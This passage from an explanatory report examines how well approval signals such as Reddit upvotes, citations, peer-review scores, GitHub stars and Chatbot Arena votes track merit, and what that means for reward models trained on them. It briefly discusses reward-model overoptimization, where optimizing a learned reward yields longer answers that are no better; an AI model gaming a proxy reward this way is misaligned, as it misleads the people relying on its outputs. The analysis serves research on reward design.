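| Many questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |
| Newcomer | 0.94 | 23.9% |

Clear writing helped newcomers even more, with an odds ratio of 1.65. The newcomer penalty is small, but it remains after controlling for the wording and the author's recent record. Readers may distrust new accounts, or newcomers may not yet know what a community likes.

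These figures estimate cause and effect only under the strong assumption that nothing unmeasured influences both the wording and the votes. For example, someone who knows a subject well may write about it clearly and also have more to say. Pictures could matter too, since the analysis covers only text and a popular picture may come with a short, simple title. Goyal and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would have to explain more than 15% of the remaining variation to eliminate the main effects, which they consider implausible. But their strongest measured control explains about 12%, so the margin is not very wide. A hidden factor could more easily account for the small effects of hedging and newcomer status.

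Even if the estimates are right, upvotes reward what interests readers, which may not be what the author needs. Someone with a broken computer has good reason to ask a narrow question, and one correct reply may help them more than many upvotes. The researchers raise this problem, and they didn't compare the votes with independent judgements of quality. They also studied posts that start discussions, whereas chatbots learn mainly from answers. Asking for help is rarely an option in an answer, so the effects of clarity and hedging are probably more relevant to chatbots.

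Paid awards, which Reddit users could buy in 2020 for posts they admired, followed a somewhat different pattern. Discussion framing also raised the odds of an award, but only by 15%, and readability did not reliably predict awards. Expressions of sadness raised the odds of "gold", a rarer paid award, by 6%. Few posts receive awards, so the study could easily have missed other effects.

### Likes and downloads

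Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, counts downloads as a record of use and likes as a record of approval. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two counts for 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of 0.36. A correlation of 1 would mean that both counts put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. Likes are therefore a weak guide to how much people use a model.

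Part of the mismatch comes from how the site counts. Likes accumulate from the day a model appears, while downloads cover only the last 30 days, so a model keeps its likes after people stop using it. Software can also download the same model repeatedly without anyone judging it good. The researchers dropped models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed their earlier filters. The correlation across the whole site could therefore be quite different.

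Downloads are a better measure of merit than likes because they reflect what people do with a model, but they are also imperfect. Users can sort models by likes or downloads, so the models at the top of either list get more exposure. Models that were popular by either count tended to have longer documentation and more code examples. Good documentation may attract users, or teams with popular models may have more reason to write it.

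### A dataset that corrects for timing

Anyone who trains a model on votes has to deal with these problems using only public data. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset includes a pair of Reddit comments only if the later one scored higher, so having more time to collect votes can't explain the winner's lead.

The rule doesn't remove herding, and the dataset's builders acknowledge that people voting separately might have given different labels. The dataset leaves out comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question, but it doesn't correct for the fame of other users.

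The builders also note that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Approval influenced the choice of threads too, because the builders started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for similar ones.

A language model trained on all 18 subreddits in the dataset picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across subreddits. The dataset's creators warn that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, such as when it is trained on cooking and tested on cars.

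They also recommend trying less training data. On the cooking subreddit, they trained a model only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score, and took no more than five pairs from any post. It did better than a model trained on all the data, except on the most lopsided test pairs, where it did about as well. This fits the voting experiments, since a lucky early vote is much more likely to decide a close contest than a lopsided one. However, the limit of five pairs per post may explain some of the improvement.

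### Predicting what a community will like

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different models recognise comments that a particular community values. Its benchmark has 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about gaming, science, politics, advice and general questions. Half the comments scored in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the rest came from the bottom 70%. The models had to tell the two groups apart.

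The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some models were only given instructions (prompting), while others were trained further on the votes (fine-tuning).

| Model | Comment alone | With a description of the community and the comment being answered |
|---|---|---|
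| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 | – |

The small fine-tuned models did better than much larger models given only instructions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't help. With plain instructions, the large models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued.

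The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes to find out why. It often rejected short or witty comments as low effort, penalised swearing that the community accepted, and failed to recognise inside jokes. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or lacked the nuance that expert communities expect. GPT-4o's existing general standard for a good comment differed from what these communities upvoted.

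The 80% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The instructions asked whether a comment would be in the top 5%, but half the test comments were. A model that didn't know this would reasonably say no most of the time, while the fine-tuned models could learn from their training data that half the answers should be yes. The prompted models could also only answer "high" or "low", and AUROC favours models that give finer scores, such as ModernBERT.

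Another limitation is that the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may follow a community's taste better from instructions alone. But they could hardly learn unwritten preferences this way, and *The Language of Approval* found that the rules of five subreddits dealt mostly with formatting, civility and what people may not post.

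The clearest evidence for local taste is that different features predicted approval in different kinds of community. *VASTU* identified these features with a simpler model that could be inspected. Polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in advice subreddits, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Writing in the first person helped in advice subreddits, where people want to hear about personal experience, but hurt in science. These are correlations, so they don't prove that readers voted because of the wording.

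A model trained on votes from all over Reddit could miss such differences. DialogRPT, an older model that Microsoft researchers built to predict Reddit scores, reached only 0.59 on the benchmark. But a single version of ModernBERT trained on all 15 communities scored 0.73, almost as high as the 0.74 average for versions trained on one community each. The single version had about fifteen times as much training data, which may have made up for the mixture of tastes. It could also often have identified the community from a comment's subject.

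Nobody knows how high a score is possible from text alone. A comment's time of posting and place in the thread also affect its votes, and *VASTU* doesn't correct for either. Music Lab suggests that even a perfect judge of taste couldn't eliminate all of the remaining error.

### Training a model to win approval

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict how well a reply would be received in a Reddit conversation. They then used it to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method. The resulting models were funnier and more engaging, and about as good at reasoning as before. Their toxicity and bias also shifted, in ways Scott and Roberts describe as consistent with the training signal.

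One would expect this from a reward based on conversation. A reply can be funny without being better reasoned, and voters in a casual thread have little reason to check its logic. The effect on toxicity is harder to predict. Toxic posts did slightly worse across the 100 subreddits in *The Language of Approval*, but *VASTU* found communities that reward casual swearing, so the effect may depend on which conversations are in the training data.

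Instead of likes, *Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024) counts "remixes", a signal closer to actual use. A remix happens when a user of Picsart, an image-editing platform, edits another user's picture. The researchers paired popular AI-generated images with unpopular ones made from the same prompt, producing three million pairs based on the choices of 1.5 million users.

The design removes several advantages unrelated to the image. Both images in a pair had similar exposure, and Picsart posted all of them under its own profile, so neither had a more famous author. The status of the people who approved an image could still matter, because a remix by a top influencer also counted as a sign of popularity.

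The reward model predicted popularity better than existing models did. Images from a generator trained with it scored higher on this reward and on other established measures. Several of those measures also come from models of human preference, so the higher scores are only limited evidence that the images were better. A remix shows that someone found a picture useful for editing, not necessarily that they admired it on its own. For example, the dataset includes a plain colour gradient and a golden frame on a black background, which are useful for making other pictures.

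### Taste, style or quality?

A reward model trained on upvotes learns a mixture, and the evidence is strongest for style and local taste. Pure luck contributes less than one might fear. Suppose readers who voted separately would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and luck reverses one label in five at random. A then wins

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of the time. With the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A stays ahead. Random luck shrinks the differences between scores and makes training less efficient, but given enough data it doesn't change which answer comes out on top.

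Luck does more harm when it is correlated with a feature of the text. A joke takes less time to write than a careful explanation, so it may reach readers earlier and collect the first votes. If the people who browse new posts have unusual tastes, herding can give their preferences extra weight. Both effects would recur across thousands of pairs, and the reward model would learn them as if they were preferences of the whole community.

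Some of the style that wins votes also makes answers better, as clear writing does. Cutting a hedge such as "perhaps" improves an answer when the writer is sure but makes it misleading when the writer is not, and a reward model trained on votes can't distinguish these cases unless the voters could. The penalty for hedging in Reddit posts was small, though a small preference can still matter when training optimizes a policy heavily for it.

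How much accuracy a model learns probably depends on the community that supplied the votes. Readers of a programming forum can test an answer by running the code, but readers of a legal forum may have no way to check the advice. On r/AskHistorians, moderators expect answers to cite sources, a standard most subreddits don't have. A model trained on those votes may well learn to prefer accurate history, but partly because the moderators had already screened the comments.

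## How well do citations and review scores track scientific merit?

Citations and review scores should be among the better approval signals for merit. A reviewer may spend hours on one manuscript, and someone who cites a paper does so under their own name, while a vote on Reddit takes a second. But scientists usually know who wrote the papers they cite, and many reviewers know who wrote the papers they judge, so an author's reputation may affect both signals.

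### The Matthew effect

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit, while little-known ones get too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The effect is hard to test because good scientists also gain status. If a Nobel laureate's papers attract more citations, the papers may simply be better. A fair test requires an author's status to change while the work stays the same.

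*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) examined whether papers gain citations after their author is appointed to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious honour for life scientists in the United States. It compared more than 3,600 papers that 424 investigators had published before their appointment with an equal number by researchers who had not received the honour. A paper can't improve after it is published, so any extra citations following the appointment must have another cause. According to The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*, the investigators' papers attracted 12% more citations than expected.

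Azoulay and colleagues describe the boost as small and short-lived. It was larger for papers in new research areas, papers in lower-profile journals and papers by authors who had been less well known. In MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, Azoulay explains that people had the most reason to be unsure of the quality of these papers.

A 12% boost is modest, turning 50 citations into 56. But most of these scientists had good reputations before the appointment, so the figure measures the effect of one more honour, not the whole advantage of being eminent. Some of the boost may also come from visibility, since news of an appointment can lead people to papers they would otherwise have missed. And matching can't rule out that the institute chose people whose work was about to catch on anyway.

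### Hiding the authors' names

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested whether reviewers favour well-known authors. WSDM is a conference on web search and data mining. They split its reviewers at random into two groups and gave each of 500 papers two reviewers from each group, apart from a few papers that ended up with three reviews. One group could see the authors' names and institutions (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). They then modelled the scores from reviewers who saw the names, roughly as

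log odds(positive score) = −1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.74 × top company + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university

where quality is the average judgement of the two reviewers who didn't see the names, in standard deviations. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. A famous author had at least 100 publications, including three at earlier WSDM conferences. The table applies the formula to a paper of average quality.

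| Advantage | Odds multiplier | Chance of a positive score | Equivalent gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14% | – |
| Top university | 1.58 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 21% | 0.61 |
| Top company | 2.10 | 25% | 0.92 |

These multipliers probably overstate the bias. Two reviews are a rough guide to quality, and the blinded reviewers' judgements of the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors' papers were better in ways those two reviewers missed, the model's estimate of the effect of fame would include that difference. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid more for papers from top companies and universities, so some were judging work they already expected to like. But the manuscripts themselves were anonymous for everyone, which may have made the names less noticeable.

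Earlier experiments on whether knowing authors' identities affects reviewers, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, had mixed results. In one, 119 reviewers judged a fabricated orthopaedics study, and those who saw the names of its supposed authors, two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, rated it more favourably. In another, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. Showing the names had no clear benefit for authors at top institutions, but authors at middle-ranking institutions did better.

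Sending every reviewer the same manuscript avoids the need to measure its quality. In the finance experiment mentioned earlier, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, wrote a paper with his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. Because both had written it, the journal could truthfully send it out under either name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports that 48% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw no name, 23% when they saw only Smith's, and 65% when they saw only Inoua's.

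Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith. The news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous* says that 821 agreed in all. The study had many reviewers but used only one paper, and few pairs of authors differ so much in standing. The result is strong evidence that status can affect reviews, but the size of the effect may not be typical.

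### Would another committee agree?

Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the psychology journals that had printed them, using invented authors and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. This looks like status bias, but nobody resubmitted a comparison set under the original names, so some of the papers might have failed a second review anyway.

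In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees to measure how often their decisions differed. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

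| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Most of the agreement was on papers that neither committee accepted. About half of the papers each committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, compared with about three quarters if the choices had been random. Many of the disagreements were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16% if borderline decisions count as agreement. But on 24 papers, one committee was unanimously for acceptance and the other unanimously against. The committees agreed especially little on which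 papers deserved talks or special mention. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses ordinary review scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. Submissions grew about 24-fold over that time, but Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement. The method seems to underestimate disagreement a little, since it predicted 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where an experiment found 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

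To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts:

score = paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's opinion of this paper

The variance in review scores was 1.28 for the part that all reviewers of a paper shared, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. After correcting for leniency, individual opinion therefore accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

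Even this estimate may overstate the reviewers' reliability. With these variances, the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, but the real committees' scores correlated at only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper read one another's comments and move their scores closer together. Huang warns that models of this kind then count the convergence as agreement about quality.

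### Noise and bias in a training label

Noise and bias can both mislabel a preference pair, but more data reduces only the noise. Suppose paper A is better than paper B by half a standard deviation of quality, and the label favors the paper with the higher average score. The table uses the 2014 variances and assumes that reviewers judge independently. In the last column, every reviewer also gives B a bonus of one standard deviation because of its authors, which is slightly more than the estimated advantage for papers from top companies at WSDM.

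| Reviewers per paper | A wins, noise only | A wins, noise and a bonus for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% |

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that the better of two papers is labelled as better, provided the reviewers' errors are random. But if the weaker paper comes from a top company and reviewers favour such papers by more than the difference in merit, adding reviewers makes the wrong label more likely, because averaging removes the random errors that sometimes let the better paper win. A reward model trained on thousands of these pairs will also learn to favour papers from top companies if they have a recognisable style.

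Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees accepted papers based on the number of references, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Some disagreement may even be useful, because when one reviewer misjudges a kind of paper, another may still accept it.

The use of AI in reviewing could replace random errors with systematic ones. Huang cites an estimate by Weixin Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified about 10.6% of the text in reviews for ICLR 2024. If many reviewers rely on the same model, they will tend to share its mistakes, and committees could agree more often without choosing better papers. Those mistakes may include the bias towards prestigious institutions that *Prestige over merit* found in AI reviewers.

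### Do high scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations its papers had received. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few very high counts wouldn't dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. The most cited paper in this rejected group had more citations than all but two accepted papers.

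They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Part of the contrast is probably statistical, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The rejected papers they couldn't trace may also have differed from those they found.

Two other questions on the review form predicted citations better than the overall score did. Reviewers' answers about whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with the accepted papers' citations at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated most strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other scientists then find easier to cite.

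### Findings that don't hold up

Researchers can test a finding without relying on approval by repeating the study with new data and checking whether the finding appears again. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three large replication projects covering psychology, economics, and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

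Experts bet on the results before the replications took place, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers knowingly accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, although they note that they can't test this with their data. A simpler possible explanation is that surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention, which could produce the pattern even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard.

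Andrew Gelman and Carol Ting (2024) criticized the study in a blog post with the same title. Gelman objected to a press release that misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". Ting questioned classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable based on whether one repeat study was statistically significant. Her objection has some force, because in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 49% of 164 papers replicated by that test, but the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen criteria.

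A reader of the post pointed out that if replicators choose findings that are either famous or doubtful, their sample will misrepresent how fame and doubt are related in science as a whole. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this selection problem by using only projects with objective rules for choosing papers.

Larger samples suggest that citations barely predict replication in either direction. Dougherty and Horne (2022) combined 190 replication attempts in psychology and related fields, 80 of them successful, in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, and found that citations didn't predict success. *Revised* (2019), a blog analysis of 99 papers from the psychology project, also found no clear difference in citations between papers that replicated and those that didn't. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included only the psychology papers that experts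 had bet on, which may partly explain why their result differs.

Dougherty and Horne also looked up citation counts for 45,144 articles that Hartgerink had already checked for statistical errors with an automated tool. Articles with at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant had 52 citations on average, and the rest had 47. But citations no longer predicted errors once the analysis controlled for field, year, journal and the number of tests in each article. Comparing raw citation counts could therefore make careless work look slightly more popular than it is.

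Scientists eventually seem to cite papers less after they fail to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14%, with the reduction growing over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change, but their data ended only a few years after the replications. Either way, a training set built from total citation counts would still include every citation a paper received before it failed to replicate.

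### Why scientists cite

Scientists cite papers for many reasons besides having used them. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own papers, so a study with clear results that support their case is more useful to them than an equally sound one without such results. They may also cite a paper to criticize it. Dougherty and Horne list other factors that are associated with high citation counts, including fashionable topics, the size of an author's social network, social media use, early posting online and the length of the title. Some authors also form citation rings to trade citations.

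Citations can also come too late. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on pea plants in 1866, but biologists recognised their importance only in 1900. Preference pairs built from citation counts in 1890 would mostly have labelled his paper the worse of the two. Such cases are probably rare. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, and that very few articles become highly cited after the usual counting period. These figures show that neglect tends to last, but they can't show whether it was deserved, because an important paper that nobody rediscovered would look like any other forgotten one.

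### When citations do track quality

Citations track merit better when merit means that other people can use the work. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* compared computer models of biological systems whose results others could reproduce with models whose results they couldn't. Between 2013 and 2020, the reproducible models received 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30% more. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in healthcare AI research, where highly cited papers more often follow reproducible practices. Scientists can build on a model that works, so some of these extra citations probably reflect real use. Others may reflect funding, if well-funded groups have both more time to document their work and more readers.

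Citations also seem more informative when added up over a career. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) found that a paper's likelihood of replicating was unrelated to its own citations or the prestige of its authors' university, but positively related to the authors' total publications and citations. Reviewers may therefore be using real evidence when they give weight to an author's track record, but apparently not when they give weight to the university. The study used a machine-learning model to estimate replicability, so its finding is less secure than one based on actual replications.

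Citations can track merit better when averaged over many papers than they do for a single paper. Suppose citations correlate with merit at only 0.2 for individual papers, and differences between university departments account for a tenth of the variation in merit. If the other influences on citations are random, averaging 100 papers from each department raises the correlation to about 0.56, and averaging 1,000 raises it to 0.9. But if famous departments attract extra citations because of their names, averaging doesn't remove that advantage. A reward model trained on pairs of papers also has to judge each paper separately, so the accuracy of a department's average doesn't automatically apply to its scores.

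Experts know things about a paper's reliability that its citation count doesn't show. In SCORE, a large American research programme on the credibility of social science, two groups of people predicted which findings would replicate and were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). None of the three automated methods was consistently effective. The human figures may slightly overstate the forecasters' accuracy, since *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, from the same programme, reports a median correlation of only 0.23 between replication and the various human and machine predictions. Still, these experts were specifically predicting whether a result would hold up, which neither citations nor overall review scores directly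 measure.

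## What happens to approval signals when people compete for them?

Professors look at citation counts when they decide whom to hire, and investors look at stars on software projects when they decide what to fund. Once approval brings jobs or money, people have a reason to seek it directly. The British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's law, in its usual form, is that a measure tends to stop measuring what it did before once people use it as a target.

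### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal. The four ways often occur together.

The regressional version happens even when nobody cheats. If a review score is merit plus random error, the top-scoring papers tend to be both good and lucky. At NeurIPS 2014, the average scores that two committees gave the same papers correlated at 0.55. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, papers that one committee scored two standard deviations above average would score about 1.1 above average with the other, on average. Choosing papers with high scores still finds better ones than choosing at random, but the chosen papers will be less good than their scores suggest.

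This effect is mild when errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can be much worse when extreme errors are more common than extreme merit. In that case, merit can fall as scores rise among the very top scores. Upvotes might behave this way, since a few posts collect enormous totals, but nobody has a good enough measure of merit to check.

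In the extremal version, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for unusual ones. For example, Reddit posts that are easier to read tend to get more upvotes, but someone who made a post as readable as possible would end up with very short sentences with almost no information.

The causal version of Goodhart's law occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A reward model trained on people's choices between such answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

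In the adversarial version, other people manipulate the signal for their own goals. A developer can buy stars to make a project look popular, which misleads anyone who relies on stars to choose software. Most of the cases below are adversarial.

### Coerced and purchased citations

A journal's impact factor includes citations from its own articles, so an editor can raise it by telling authors to cite the journal more. Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, surveyed academics in 18 disciplines at American universities. About 12,000 replied, and they named 612 journals whose editors had asked for citations unrelated to a paper's content. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* reports that 14.1% of respondents had experienced such coercion. It also describes a smaller survey at an American environmental health institute, where 22.7% of 220 researchers had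 received reviews asking for unnecessary citations to the reviewer's own papers.

Only about one in ten of the academics Fong and Wilhite contacted replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But the surveys also miss citations that authors add before anyone asks. *Researchers pressured by editors to make superfluous citations* (Physics Today, 2012) reports that in an earlier survey by the same researchers, 86% of respondents called coercion inappropriate, yet 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for coercion.

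Authors can also buy citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a scientist, wrote 20 papers in his name with a language model and bought him 50 citations from a company. They had found the company by investigating five real authors whose citation counts had suddenly jumped. For these authors, 96% of the citations in their best year were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for similar authors. Ten papers each cited the same 45 publications by one of the five authors.

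To look for similar cases, Ibrahim and colleagues defined a citation concentration index, the largest number n for which n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations in an older database, 99% had an index of 12 or less, while the five suspicious authors scored from 23 to 45 on Google Scholar. Some Nobel laureates also have high scores because other scientists cite many of their papers together. But such bulk citations never made up more than 20% of the total for any laureate or other highly cited scientist, so a high index combined with a large share of bulk citations is a better warning sign than a high index alone.

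In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers that five accounts suspected of selling citations had uploaded to ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had received 22 of their 27 citations from these groups, and another 224 of 436. The accounts began posting several papers a month in about 2022, and language models apparently wrote many of these papers.

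Identical reference lists are very unusual in honest research, but the researchers could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some lists may look identical only because the references that differ are missing. Being cited in a group also doesn't prove that an author paid, because sellers seem to add other people's papers as cover.

These purchases are small compared with a famous scientist's citation count, but many papers receive only a handful of citations in their first few years, so ten purchased citations would put a neglected paper ahead of them. A preference pair based on citation counts would favour the paper whose author had paid.

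### Reviewers who help one another

Some computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. In a collusion ring, reviewers who have also submitted papers bid for one another's work and praise it regardless of quality. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) cites reports from 2020 and 2021 that such rings were becoming more common at major conferences.

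It is hard to say how common collusion rings are, because honest reviewers also bid for papers close to their own work. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud-detection methods on two realistic sets of bids. In one, colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of the other members' papers without being detected. Conferences can make this harder by requiring everyone to bid on, say, 20 papers. If a ring has fewer papers than that, its members must also bid on papers by outsiders, and may end up reviewing those instead.

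If one of three reviewers dishonestly gives a paper three points more than it deserves, the paper's average rises by a full point. That is more than the typical random error in an average of three reviews, which is about 0.65 points with the NeurIPS 2014 variances. Colluding reviewers also always err in favour of their own ring, so their errors don't average out.

### Bought and exchanged stars

GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, lets users give a project a star to bookmark it or show appreciation. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of one another. Someone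 who sells stars and promises quick delivery will find it hard to avoid both patterns.

The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. After removing projects that fake accounts had probably starred only as camouflage, the researchers were left with 18,617 that seemed to have had fake-star campaigns. Campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. They involved about 17% of the projects that received at least 50 stars in July 2024. That share is high partly because sellers often deal in batches of at least 50, while most projects that don't buy stars never receive that many in a month.

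Nobody can check directly whether a star is fake, so the researchers looked for other signs of fraud. About 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Their method also flagged 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. Both results suggest that the method finds dishonest projects, although GitHub may have deleted some of the flagged projects for other reasons, such as piracy.

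For these projects, a high star count was often a sign of danger. Most of the deleted ones had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably malware in disguise. One project the researchers reported to GitHub contained code that stole cryptocurrency, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were suspected fakes.

Buying stars doesn't seem to work well for honest projects. A 1% rise in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% after a 1% rise in real ones. After two months, projects with more fake stars tended to gain slightly fewer real ones. This doesn't prove that fake stars drove users away, because people who buy stars may also maintain their software poorly.

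Developers also trade stars through websites and chat groups. He and colleagues count these stars as fake but don't estimate how many there are. Their method probably misses many of them, since a real developer who trades a few stars a month looks much like any other user.

Scientists can trade authorship in a similar way, by adding a colleague to a paper and expecting the same in return. In Fong and Wilhite's survey, 35.5% of respondents had added an author who contributed very little. Much of this was probably deference rather than trade, because assistant professors had 90% higher odds of doing it than full professors, who have less need to please anyone. Estimates depend heavily on how undeserved authorship is defined. *Beyond genuine collaboration*, a review of authorship practices, puts the rate in the health sciences at 18% when researchers judge for themselves and 51% under medical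 journals' formal criteria.

Colleagues who can award one another bonuses, and forum users who can give one another reputation points, have the same opportunity. As with mutual thanks between scientists, mutual praise alone is poor evidence of a deal. A better test would compare the same people's praise before and after it began to earn them something. A sudden rise in returned praise would suggest trading, although some people might just have started recording gratitude they already felt.

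### AI developers competing for votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

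When a developer tests several versions of a model and picks the highest score, luck tends to inflate that score, even if the versions are identical. Suppose the developer tests ten copies of one model, and each score has a margin of error of ±20 points. The highest score will be about 16 points too high on average. With a margin of ±5 points, it will be about 4 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four competitors in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine competitors in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from the noise.

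The two sides also disagreed about how much developers gain. The paper by Singh and colleagues reports simulated gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. New votes remove the effect of luck, because nobody selected the model for doing well on them, but they don't remove any advantage from tailoring a model to the site's voters.

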